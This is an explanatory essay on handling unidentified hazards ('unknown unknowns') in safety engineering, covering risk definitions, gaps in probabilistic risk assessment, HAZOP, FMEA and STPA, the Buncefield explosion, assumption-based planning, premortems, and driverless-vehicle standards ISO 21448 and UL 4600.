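# Managing unknown unknowns in safety engineering and advanced AI

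## What unknown unknowns are and what can be done about them

An unknown unknown is a hazard, or a route to harm, that nobody responsible for a system has thought of. Most safety engineering methods deal with hazards that somebody has named. Analysts enter these in a risk register (the list of hazards an organisation tracks), judge how likely and how severe each one is, and choose measures against it. An unknown unknown never enters the register, so nobody judges it or guards against it. Engineers in nuclear power, spaceflight and other industries have still had to find ways to deal with such hazards.

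### The basic terms

In an imaginary small factory, an operator lays a sheet of metal on the bed of a hydraulic press, and a heavy ram comes down and stamps it. A light curtain stands in front of the ram. It is a row of light beams running from a transmitter to a receiver, and the press stops when a hand breaks a beam.

A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm, and here it is the moving ram. *Risk* also accounts for how likely that harm is. SEBoK's *Risk Management*, a chapter of an online reference work for systems engineers, lists two international definitions of risk. The broader one is the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Safety engineers mostly use the narrower one, the probability that harm occurs combined with its severity. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with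 the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. Similarly, the light curtain reduces the risk from the press, but the moving ram is still a hazard. The paper also counts awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows of a hole in the road around the corner runs less risk from it. An unidentified hazard therefore poses more risk than the same hazard would if people knew about it, because nobody is taking care to avoid it.

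The factory's staff know that the press's main valve wears out, but not how fast it wears with this oil at this temperature. This is a *known unknown*, a question about a hazard that an organisation knows it cannot yet answer. The staff can write the question down and order a test. They also know that oil mist from a leaking hose can catch fire. The safety engineer has estimated that such a fire would happen once in a thousand years, although the hoses leak every winter. This is an *underappreciated risk*, a known hazard that people judged far less likely or less severe than it was.

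Then the factory takes an order for parts in polished steel. A polished sheet can reflect a beam around the operator's hand and into the receiver, so the ram keeps moving with the hand beneath it. Nobody at the factory has thought of reflections, so for them this hazard is an *unknown unknown*.

The line between underappreciated risks and unknown unknowns is less firm than the definitions suggest. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, class both Space Shuttle losses as underappreciated risks, while Massie and Morris, in *Risk Acceptance Personality Paradigm*, use the foam strike on Columbia as an example of an unknown unknown. Engineers knew that foam could damage the orbiter but did not consider it credible that foam could make a hole in the wing, so the label depends on how specifically one describes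 the hazard. For many purposes the distinction matters little, and Benjamin et al. group both as "UU" risks because a calculation can miss either.

### Unknown to whom

"Unknown" always means unknown to some person or group. Suppose the light curtain's manufacturer warns about reflective surfaces in its manual, and a night-shift technician once saw the press fail to stop and tilted the sheet to fix the problem. Both know of the hazard, but it is still missing from the risk register. Kaplan and Garrick made the point with a case from Los Angeles, where somebody had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said it was safe to reach in, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. *Forecasting Unknown-Unknowns by Boosting the Risk Radar within the Risk Intelligent Organisation* (Marshall, Ojiako and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect in security work. When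 a government withholds its evidence about a threat, officials with clearance know the threat well, while the public may not know it exists.

*Characterizing unknown unknowns* (Kim, 2012) sorts the reasons why a risk goes unidentified into three groups. The knowledge may not exist, the people concerned may be unable to get at it, or they may have it and ignore it. Kim applied the scheme to Hurricane Katrina, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, and concluded that none of them involved a true unknown unknown. That conclusion relies heavily on hindsight, because before a disaster the warning that turns out to matter is mixed in with many others that come to nothing. Kim also chose three famous cases and left testing the scheme on real projects to later research. Even so, some of what surprises an organisation is already in somebody's head or files, so it is worth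 asking around.

People in an organisation can also be unaware of knowledge it already has. An article in Aerospace America uses the term "unknown knowns" for knowledge that includes the design standards, formulas and safety margins engineers inherit from earlier generations. Losing track of this knowledge is dangerous when conditions change, because if nobody remembers what a margin was for, a new design can use it up without anyone noticing.

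A group may know a hazard in one setting and overlook it in another. Massie and Morris quote the Senate testimony that the astronaut Frank Borman gave after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967. NASA had studied fire in flight at length before the Gemini 7 mission, and crews had a procedure for venting the cabin to space if one broke out. The fatal test took place on the launch pad with pure oxygen in the cabin. By Borman's account, nobody in the test organisation or the programme office considered the test hazardous.

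### Chance, missing values and missing scenarios

People use the word "uncertainty" for several conditions that call for different remedies. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out the categories the nuclear industry uses.

Some uncertainty is due to chance and is called aleatory. An engineer who knows the exact failure rate of a hose on the press still cannot predict which month it will burst. The rest is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. *Parameter uncertainty* concerns the value of a quantity already in the model, such as that failure rate. Serious failures are rare, so there is little data, and analysts express their doubt as a probability distribution over possible values. *Model uncertainty* arises when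 analysts do not know how to represent something. One example in the guidance is how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave after cooling has failed.

*Completeness uncertainty*, the kind that matters most here, concerns contributors to risk that are missing from the model. Drouin and colleagues separate the contributors that analysts knowingly left out from those that nobody has recognised. For example, analysts may know that a nuclear plant's risk analysis omits earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. They can then make a deliberately pessimistic calculation to check whether the omission could change the decision. They can't do this for a contributor that nobody has recognised, so the guidance relies on other means such as *safety margins*, the distance kept between the calculated risk or load and the acceptable limit.

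Mixing up these kinds of uncertainty wastes effort. Ten more years of hose records would narrow the estimated range of the hose's failure rate, but they would not help the factory find out about the polished steel.

### Why a risk calculation covers only what it lists

*Probabilistic risk assessment*, or PRA, is a calculation of total risk that lists accident scenarios and adds up their probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick reduced it to a set of questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set:

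R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, describe how analysts build such a set in practice. The analysts start with a diagram of the system and use it to derive initiating events, which are the first departures from normal operation. They then trace the sequences of further failures that could lead from each event to an accident. They break every failure down into smaller ones until they reach parts for which data exist, then use those data to calculate a figure for the whole system.

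Suppose the factory's analyst lists three ways in which the press could crush a hand, with invented yearly probabilities of 1 in 10,000 for a stuck valve, 1 in 20,000 for a failed relay and 1 in 50,000 for an operator who disables the curtain. These add up to 17 in 100,000, or about 1 in 5,900. If the reflection has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the true total is 117 in 100,000, nearly seven times as high. The analyst's arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the reflection, and more careful work on the valve, the relay and the operator would not add it. Everett and Dezfuli complain that the uncertainty ranges analysts usually report have the same defect, since they cover doubt about the listed events and give decision-makers false confidence about the rest.

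Garrick, one of the pioneers of quantitative risk analysis, later wrote that incompleteness stands out above every other criticism of the method. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) noted in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* that different methods of listing scenarios can produce different sets for the same problem. NASA's training presentation *Understanding Risk* (2024) states that unknown and underappreciated risk may add to the total risk of a system beyond the risk from individual scenarios.

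Kaplan and Garrick gave two replies to critics who distrust every analysis because of the scenarios nobody thought of. One was that the same limit applies to every alternative, including not building, so it cannot by itself count against any one of them. This is logically correct, but the limit may affect some options more than others. Everett and Dezfuli observe that the known causes of failure can be a small fraction of the total, especially in new systems. A familiar design therefore has an advantage that its calculated risk does not show.

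The other reply was to add one more entry to the list, s_N+1, for every scenario not already on it. The entry makes the omission visible and requires analysts to estimate the probability of this "other" category. They can use the fact that no such scenario has yet occurred as evidence. For a new machine, though, this evidence is weak, because a few months without incident would be likely even if the machine had a serious unidentified hazard.

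### Where the phrase comes from

American defence and aerospace engineers were using the phrase "unknown unknowns" by the late 1960s. In 1968 Lieutenant General William B. Bunker divided the technical problems of complex weapons into known unknowns and unknown unknowns. In 1969 *Fortune* magazine used the industry's shorthand, "unk-unks", in a headline about the aircraft maker Lockheed. The idea reached the wider public on 12 February 2002, when a reporter asked the US Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, about the lack of evidence that Iraq had supplied terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld answered by distinguishing known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and was much mocked for it at the time.

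This distinction is often confused with an older one between risk and uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people can work out the odds, as an insurer does with fires, and "uncertainty" for cases where they have no basis for doing so. Knight's uncertainty includes many things that people have already identified. For example, the factory may have no data on how a brand-new type of seal will fail, but the seal is a known unknown because people know to ask how it will fail. Kaplan and Garrick would not have accepted Knight's distinction, because they defined probability as a degree of belief and held that when data are short there is nothing to use except probability.

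### Managing what nobody can name

By definition, nobody can plan a measure against a particular unknown unknown. But some measures work without identifying the hazard first, and these fall into four kinds: search, estimate, rank and close, and degrade safely.

*Search* means looking where unnamed hazards are likely to be. Kim cites earlier work by Loch, Solt and Bailey, who found that weak knowledge about one part of a project can signal unknown unknowns there, without showing what they are. At the factory, the weak knowledge is about the new material. An engineer who asks what has changed since the last safety review will find the polished steel, and may then call the maker of the light curtain or run the press with a dummy hand on the bed. Once the press crushes the dummy, the engineer knows that reflections can defeat the curtain, but not at which angles or how often. The hazard is now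 a known unknown, and the engineer can name the *knowledge gap*, meaning missing or weak knowledge about a hazard, its causes, its likelihood or the measures against it.

The find is also evidence about what else may be hidden. To *estimate* is to judge how many hazards remain unseen, based on how quickly the search turns up new ones or on the record of similar machines. Everett and Dezfuli give an example from rocketry, where failure rates have historically fallen no lower than about 1 in 200 launches. If the probabilities of the listed failure scenarios for a new rocket add up to far less than that, the most likely explanation is that the list is incomplete. If the managers at the factory find another fault in the guarding on every day of trials, they have reason to keep searching and to hold a larger safety margin in the meantime.

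By now the factory has more open questions than it has time for, so it has to *rank and close* them. The reflection goes near the top, because somebody could lose a hand and an afternoon of tests would settle most of the question. The factory can close the question by measuring the dangerous angles, or by changing the machine so that the answer no longer matters, for instance by moving the curtain away from the sheet.

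Some hazards will escape all of this. A system that *degrades safely* gives up some function in a planned way to limit the harm from a fault or a surprise. The factory could fit a control that moves the ram only while the operator holds down two buttons, one with each hand, well clear of the bed. Letting go of either button stops the press, putting it in its *safe state*. The control protects the operator from anything that blinds the light curtain, including the reflection, even if nobody ever discovers it. Safe degradation also has blind spots. For example, this control does not protect a colleague who reaches in from the side.

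The four steps come in this order because of what each one needs. An estimate draws on the record of a search, and nobody can rank gaps before finding them. The two-button control is the exception, because the designer has to include it before the search is over. The sequence also runs more than once. If the press stops and nobody can explain why, the stop is a new clue, and the factory should search again before restarting the machine.

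These measures cost money and reduce performance. Massie and Morris note that some space programmes cannot accommodate large margins in mass or cost, so they design against the risks they know and wait for the unknown ones to appear. They argue that allowing for unknown unknowns in early decisions would change only a few of those decisions and could lower the total cost by avoiding later rework. *Residual risk*, the risk that remains after all measures have been taken, is never zero, and it includes risk that nobody has modelled.

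## Searching for gaps before a system operates

Before a system starts up, engineers can search its design, the records of similar systems and the assumptions behind their own plans. They usually search the design with a structured method, breaking the system into parts and asking the same questions about each part. The questions lead a team to consider dangers its members weren't already worried about, but they also influence where the team looks.

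A petrol tank at a fuel depot is simple enough to illustrate several of these methods. Petrol arrives by pipeline from a distant refinery. An operator in a control room watches the level on a gauge and closes the tank's inlet valve when the tank is nearly full. If the level keeps rising, a separate high-level switch should sound an alarm and shut the valve.

### Three methods on one tank

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. It is the most common method of analysing hazards in the process industries, according to Primatech's *Comparison of Process Hazard Analysis (PHA) Methods* (2017). A team of five or six people from different disciplines takes one section of the plant at a time and states what should happen there, for example that petrol flows in until the level reaches a mark. The team then combines quantities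 such as flow and level with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to describe possible deviations, and asks what could cause each one and what would follow.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence the team might record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No flow into the tank | Valve closes while the pipeline is running | Pressure surge in the pipeline |
| More | Level above the mark | Gauge sticks | Petrol overflows and may catch fire |
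| Reverse | Petrol runs back into the pipeline | Pump stops and a one-way valve leaks | Contaminated fuel for another customer |
| As well as | Water arrives with the petrol | Water left in the pipeline after a test | Corroded tank floor |
| Other than | Diesel arrives instead of petrol | Refinery sends the wrong batch | A tank of unusable fuel |

The guide word "more" makes the team discuss an overflow even if no member has ever seen one. But no guide word helps with the last column, which depends on what the team knows about spilled petrol. The method also looks for departures from the intended operation, so it is poor at showing that the intended operation is itself unsafe. And because the team works section by section, it can overlook problems that develop between sections.

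In *failure modes and effects analysis*, or FMEA, analysts list the ways each part can fail and trace the effect of each failure up to the whole system. The gauge can stick, read too low or lose its signal. The high-level switch can fail to trip, and since it does nothing on a normal day, it could stay broken for months before anyone noticed. The analysts score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a *risk priority number*. On scales of 1 to 10, a stuck gauge with scores of 9, 4 and 8 gets 288.

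*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) notes that FMEA considers only one cause of an effect at a time. On the tank's worksheet, the row for the gauge would list the switch as the safeguard against an overflow, and the row for the switch would list the operator watching the gauge. Each row looks acceptable, but no row covers the gauge and the switch being out of order at the same time. *Fault tree analysis* deals with such combinations by working backwards from an accident to the sets of failures that could cause it, but the analysts have to name the accident first.

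*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, was the answer of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, to accidents in which every part works as designed. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller gets. They then take each control action and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command to close the inlet valve, these could be:

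- The operator does not give the command when the tank is nearly full.
- The operator gives it when closing the valve is dangerous, for instance because the whole flow then goes into a neighbouring tank that is almost full.
- The operator gives it too late, or in the wrong order, before opening another path for the petrol.
- The command stops too soon and leaves the valve partly open. (For other actions, the danger may be that the command goes on too long.)

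The next step is to work out how each of these could come about. Suppose another customer stops taking fuel, and the pipeline company sends the extra flow to the depot without phoning the operator. The operator, who worked out the filling time from the old rate, is busy elsewhere when the tank fills up, and only the switch can now stop the petrol. FMEA has no row for this, because no part has failed. A HAZOP team could find it by considering "more flow", but only if somebody thought of the missed phone call.

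According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), STPA is often regarded as a superset of the older methods, because it covers the causes they find and adds unsafe interactions. But it covers only the controllers and links in the diagram, and only the losses that the analysts named at the start. It also helps little with what petrol does after it leaves the tank, since nobody controls that. The driverless car developer Waymo has used STPA alongside fault trees and FMEA, and values it mainly for finding interactions that are not obvious, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

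### How much the methods find

Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing unknown risk*, a literature review led from Delft University of Technology, report a significant gap between the accident scenarios that chemical companies foresee and those that occur in major accidents. They argue that this gap helps explain why the major accident rate in the Netherlands and Belgium has stopped falling, but they neither measure the gap nor test the explanation. One reason they give for the gap is that a company may let one worst case stand for a whole group of scenarios, which hides the smaller and more likely ones. Another is that a company may look only at single failures.

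The review also sorts 44 risks by how unknown they are. Two of its authors had compiled the list from regulators' experience in the Dutch chemical industry. Only one risk is a danger that nobody could know about, and one, included as the opposite extreme, is fully controlled. Of the others, nine are familiar enough for a company to act on at once, and 18 need investigation. Another nine are little more than conditions in which something might go wrong, such as the loss of expertise when staff leave, and all that is known of the last seven is that they exist. (These four groups add up to 43, although the review gives their total as 42.) Because the entries are types of risk, the counts do not show how often each type leads to an accident, but they do suggest that a company has many knowable risks to search for.

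Hospitals have produced some of the few direct comparisons between foreseen failures and later events. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, describe an FMEA of lung cancer radiotherapy at a British hospital. A team of seven spent about 30 staff hours on it and identified 36 ways the treatment process could fail. The hospital's records for two years contained 38 relevant incidents, and 13 of these (34%) matched none of the failures the team had identified. Six were delays and three were problems with appointment times. The rest were two missed scans, a patient who was not told of a change in the aim of treatment, and a technical fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

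None of the 38 incidents was worse than a minor radiation incident, so the study is weak evidence of how well teams can foresee disasters with FMEA. The 34% also depends on how broadly the team worded its entries. One entry was that a planner produces a treatment plan the machine cannot deliver, which could have many causes. With narrower entries, more incidents would have counted as unforeseen.

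Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared two methods at a London service for patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Two teams, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks on the same day. One team used a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72 risks in six hours, including lunch. The other used a structured what-if technique, in which facilitators ask what would happen if each step went wrong, and found 61 risks in two hours. Only 17 of those 61 had a full match on the FMEA list, and 33 had no match. The FMEA team gave its top rating to 12 risks that it wanted to analyse further, and none of these had a full match on the what-if list.

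Potts and colleagues estimated from the overlap that there were about 190 risks in total. The teams had found roughly 110 between them, counting partial matches as half, so they would have missed about 80. The estimate may be too low, because two teams with the same diagram are likely to miss the same things. The study also cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, two groups applied FMEA to the same process and also found few risks in common.

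Comparisons of STPA with other techniques have given mixed results. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups, which analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once each, on a different system each time. STPA produced 44.3% of the software safety requirements that the groups reported, FMEA 32.6% and fault trees 23.1%. STPA also took longest, averaging 116 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. It produced 36% more requirements than FMEA overall, but only about 10% more per minute of work. The percentages cover only reported requirements, so they do not measure how many requirements every group missed.

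Sulaman and colleagues found that FMEA and STPA gave similar results for a car's forward collision avoidance system, but their lead author had already analysed the same system with STPA, and knowledge from that analysis may have carried over. In a comparison on an aircraft wheel brake, STPA exposed hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted, but Leveson, who developed STPA, led that study. The most favourable practical result comes from Google, where two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which proposes using STPA for advanced AI, reports that the engineers found defects behind at least four major incidents, and that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented those incidents.

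These studies support using STPA for software and human control, but none of them shows that any method finds most of a system's hazards.

### Buncefield and the missing explosion

On the night of 10 December 2005, the Buncefield oil depot north of London was filling Tank 912 with petrol from a pipeline. At about 3 a.m. the level gauge stuck, so the control room's screen showed a steady level while petrol kept coming in. The independent high-level switch also failed. Shortly after 5:30 the tank began to overflow, and more than 250,000 litres of petrol poured down its side. Some of it broke into droplets and evaporated, forming a cloud of vapour that spread beyond the site and exploded at 6:01. The explosion and the fire, which burned for days, injured 43 people and damaged nearby homes and offices.

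The depot's designers had foreseen an overflow, which is why the tank had a high-level switch. But the safety report required by the regulators treated a large pool fire as the worst credible accident. It left out a massive open-air explosion of petrol vapour, which neither the industry nor the regulators considered credible at such a site. A HAZOP team with the same beliefs would have identified the deviation "more level" but listed its consequence as a pool fire. The planning rules for land around the depot also relied on the pool fire scenario.

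Explosions of this type had happened before. Petrol tanks overflowed and vapour clouds exploded at Newark, New Jersey, in 1983 and at Naples in 1985, and a petrol leak caused another such explosion at Saint-Herblain, France, in 1991. Some people in the industry therefore knew of the hazard, but companies and regulators had not included it in the scenarios they used for fuel depots.

Nicola Paltrinieri and colleagues call such events atypical scenarios, meaning accidents that ordinary hazard identification leaves out because they do not fit expectations. In 2013 they published DyPASI (Dynamic Procedure for Atypical Scenarios Identification), a procedure for finding them. Analysts begin with a conventional study and draw its results as a bow-tie diagram, with causes on the left, a critical event such as an overflow in the middle, and consequences on the right. They then search accident databases,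 near-miss reports and scientific studies for events that involve the same substances and equipment. They rank these events by relevance and severity, and add the important ones to the diagram as new chains of cause and consequence. Finally, they check which safety measures would interrupt each new chain, and repeat the search as new information appears.

For a depot like Buncefield, a search for petrol tank overflows would have brought up Newark and Naples. The analysts would then have added a chain of events from overflow to vapour cloud to explosion, and would have had to ask whether anything at the site detected vapour. This case is easy in hindsight because we know which records mattered. In 2005 an analyst would also have found many irrelevant accidents, and could have ranked the explosions too low. Paltrinieri and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on liquefied natural gas terminals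 and on carbon capture and storage, which have little accident history to check the results against. DyPASI also cannot identify a type of accident that has had no precedent or early warning.

### Questioning the assumptions

One way to search for gaps is to examine a plan's assumptions. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed *assumption-based planning* for the US Army and described it in a 1993 report. Planners list a plan's assumptions and pick out the "load-bearing" ones, whose failure would require major changes to the plan. They then identify which of these are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could break them within the period the plan covers. For each vulnerable assumption, they choose signposts that would warn of its failure, actions that make failure less likely, and actions that prepare for it.

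At the fuel depot, one load-bearing assumption is that the operator knows how fast petrol is arriving, which is vulnerable because the pipeline company can change the rate. The depot could install a flow meter with an alarm in the control room as a signpost, make the assumption less likely to fail by having the company agree to telephone before any change, and prepare for failure by keeping spare room in the tank. The hard part is writing the assumption down, since people seldom notice what they take for granted. It can help to go through the operating instructions one at a time and ask what would have to be true for each to make sense.

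A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also contains assumptions. The people who write one normally want to show that the system is safe, so they have little reason to look for evidence that it isn't. In 2006 a fuel leak caused a fire on a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway.

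John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute proposed that authors list the reasons their argument could be wrong and try to eliminate them. Suppose the depot claims that the high-level switch will stop an overflow because it passed a test in March. A doubt can be about the claim itself (the switch may lose power), the evidence for it (the tester may have recorded the wrong result), or whether the claim follows from the evidence (a switch that worked in March may not work in December).

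At Buncefield, someone who pursued this third doubt and asked how the switch could pass a test and then fail in use might have discovered that it was inoperable. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the people who installed and maintained the switch did not understand what the padlock was for and left it off. An organisation can also count how many of its listed doubts it has eliminated, but eliminating eight out of ten does not make the claim 80% likely to be true, because the list may omit an important doubt.

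A *premortem* draws out doubts that people might otherwise keep to themselves. In the exercise, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its project has already failed badly. Each member writes down reasons for the failure, and the team then collects these and looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Because the exercise presumes failure, a junior engineer can criticise the plan without seeming disloyal.

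Klein wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The figure comes from an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. They asked people to explain events, varying whether an event was in the past or the future and whether its outcome was certain. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when the outcome was certain, while placing the event in the past made little difference by itself. The researchers counted and classified the reasons but did not check whether they were correct. The experiment supports telling a team that the project has definitely failed, but it does not show that the team will find 30% more of the real hazards. Klein and two colleagues later found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan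 more than other kinds of critique did. This is useful against overconfidence but does not show how many real problems a premortem finds.

### Choosing where to look hardest

No organisation can search everywhere with equal care. Ranga Ramasesh and Tyson Browning, who study project management, identified six factors that make unknown unknowns more likely. Browning's *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects* explains how to use them. Complexity is the number and variety of a system's parts and the links between them. Complicatedness depends on the observer, so a depot that a veteran easily understands may baffle a new operator. Dynamism is the tendency to change, as when a pipeline's flow rate varies from hour to hour.

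The other factors concern people and information. Equivocality means imprecise information, such as an instruction to stop filling when the tank is "almost full". Mindlessness covers habits of perception that keep people from noticing signs of trouble, such as relying too much on past experience. Project pathologies are features of an organisation that keep problems hidden, for example managers punishing people who bring bad news.

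Browning applies each factor to six aspects of a project: the product, the work process, the organisation, the tools, the goals and the surroundings. This gives a grid of 36 places to look. A depot manager might start with the dynamism of the surroundings, since the pipeline company can change its deliveries at any time, or with the complicatedness of the organisation, if several experienced operators have just retired. Browning suggests eleven tools for searching these places, including long interviews, independent reviews of plans, data from past projects and rewards for people who report problems.

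One reader objected that none of this detects anything, because it only raises awareness and looks convincing in hindsight. Browning replied that some of the tools do examine the conditions in which surprises arise, and that people could have known about many past surprises if they had examined the right things earlier. The reader has a point, since the post gives no figures on how often the grid leads people to the right place. The factors are better used to divide up limited search time than to test for hidden hazards. As a rough rule, Browning suggests that it may make sense to stop if a reasonable effort across the grid finds nothing, but that the search should continue if problems keep appearing.

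### Hazards outside the categories

Structured methods are often criticised for finding only the problems that fit their categories, and the warfarin study supports this criticism. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major problem, but both teams' lists largely omitted it because the task diagram covered only work that the service controlled directly. In the FMEA session, somebody asked whether patients understood their treatment. The group set the question aside because it did not fit the procedure, and it never reached the final list. Neither team mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinics took blood samples.

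Searching without categories also has drawbacks. Hsu and Weir (2014), in *Technical Risk Identification at Program Inception*, a report for the American space industry, observe that most programmes rely mainly or entirely on personal experience to identify risks. People then tend to assume that whatever has gone well before will go well again, and a few people can dominate brainstorming sessions. Checklists help people remember past problems but may leave out new ones. Even a premortem is limited to what its participants know or can imagine.

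Hsu and Weir recommend using at least two methods at every project milestone, one based on experience and one on analysis. The warfarin results partly support this, since the two-hour what-if session identified 33 risks that had no match in the longer FMEA. But that session also brought in new people, who may have mattered as much as the new method. A second method adds little if it uses the same diagram, because both searches then stop at the same boundary.

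It therefore makes sense to vary the boundary and the people as well as the method. Potts and colleagues advise teams to record issues that seem out of scope and review them regularly, in case the scope needs to change. Hsu and Weir suggest looking at the fringes of a system, even slightly outside the contract. For the fuel depot, this could be as simple as inviting someone from the pipeline company to the HAZOP.

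## Finding gaps through testing and operating experience

A running system meets conditions that nobody chose, so tests and everyday use can expose hazards that a search of diagrams and accident records missed. To learn from a surprise, engineers have to notice it, judge how much harm it could have done, and tell the people who run similar systems. In the 1970s, the nuclear industry failed to pass on such a warning, which contributed to a reactor core meltdown.

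### Four areas of driving scenarios

A driverless shuttle whose software recognises pedestrians by their outline might fail to recognise a man carrying a large painting across the road, even though no part has broken. The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults and does not cover this case. ISO 21448 complements it by covering hazards that arise when there is no fault but the specification or design is inadequate for the situation. In ISO 21448, *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF) means the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings. A condition that exposes a shortcoming, like the painting, is called a triggering condition.

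*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains how ISO 21448 assigns every relevant scenario to one of four areas. For the shuttle, they might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in daylight | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera at a crossing |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a horse and cart that nobody expected, which the shuttle follows safely | Area 3: the man with the painting |

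In area 2, engineers change the vehicle until the known scenarios are acceptably unlikely to cause hazardous behaviour, but in area 3 they first have to find the scenarios. Once a tester discovers the problem with the painting, that scenario moves to area 2. The engineers might then make the shuttle slow down for any object it cannot identify, and if this works in tests, the scenario moves to area 1.

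The search begins with a systematic review of weaknesses in the design and conditions that could trigger them. An engineer might ask what could hide a person's outline. Simulation then covers far more combinations of conditions than a team could discuss. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes methods that start from a partly specified scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out in front of the vehicle, and sample values for the missing details. Other methods combine features, such as rain and a parked van, to see how they interact. A simulator can run cases that would be rare or dangerous on a real road, but it varies only what its programmers put in, so more runs will never produce something they left out, such as a painting.

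Driving on real streets can reveal a scenario like the painting even if no one has thought of it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests among the methods that ISO 21448 recommends for unknown scenarios. These methods are slow, and they sample only the places, seasons and hours in which the vehicles drive.

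The size of each area shows how many scenarios it contains, not how risky they are. Fixing fifty problems that each occur once a decade may therefore improve the shuttle's safety less than fixing one that occurs every week.

### What evidence ends the search

Before release, the developer must argue that the residual risk meets a criterion chosen in advance. Engineers can evaluate the risk from known scenarios directly. For unknown scenarios, ISO 21448 relies on statistical testing, in which vehicles drive far enough that an unacceptably frequent hazard would probably have appeared. But *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard gives no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. The standard instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk, so deciding when to stop testing still takes judgement.

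*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that a catalogue of scenarios may not spare developers billions of miles of test driving, as intended, if triggering events have a heavy tail. In that case, a very large number of individually rare events together make up much of the risk.

Suppose the shuttle meets one dangerous surprise every 1,000 km on average in each of two towns. In the first town, ten scenarios cause all the surprises, and each occurs once every 10,000 km. In the second, 10,000 scenarios cause them, and each occurs once every 10 million km. A test fleet that drives 100,000 km will meet about 100 surprises in either town. In the first town, it will almost certainly meet all ten scenarios, and fixing them will remove nearly all the danger. In the second, almost every surprise will be different, and fixing all of them will remove about 1% of the danger.

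In a place like the second town, a developer may not be able to afford enough testing to find most of the hazardous scenarios, even if the vehicle handles every known one well. *Positive Trust Balance* therefore treats both improvement during development and monitoring after release as essential. ISO 21448 also requires developers to define a process for monitoring vehicles in the field.

### Indicators that an assumption is false

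UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, ties this monitoring to the safety case. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a vehicle is safe under the standard if its remaining risk meets the safety case's definition of acceptable. This gives the people who write the safety case a lot of freedom to decide what "safe" means, which UL 4600 partly offsets with long lists of unusual conditions for them to consider.

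It also requires *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold. The developer has to monitor them and act when one crosses its limit. For the shuttle, some could be:

| Claim in the safety case | What the developer measures | Sign that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The camera recognises pedestrians at least 40 m away | Distance at which it first recognises each person | More than 1 person in 10,000 is closer than 40 m |
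| Drivers seldom overtake the shuttle at stops | Overtakings per 100 stops | More than 2 |
| Remote staff answer calls for help within 10 seconds | Time taken to answer | More than 1 call in 1,000 takes longer |

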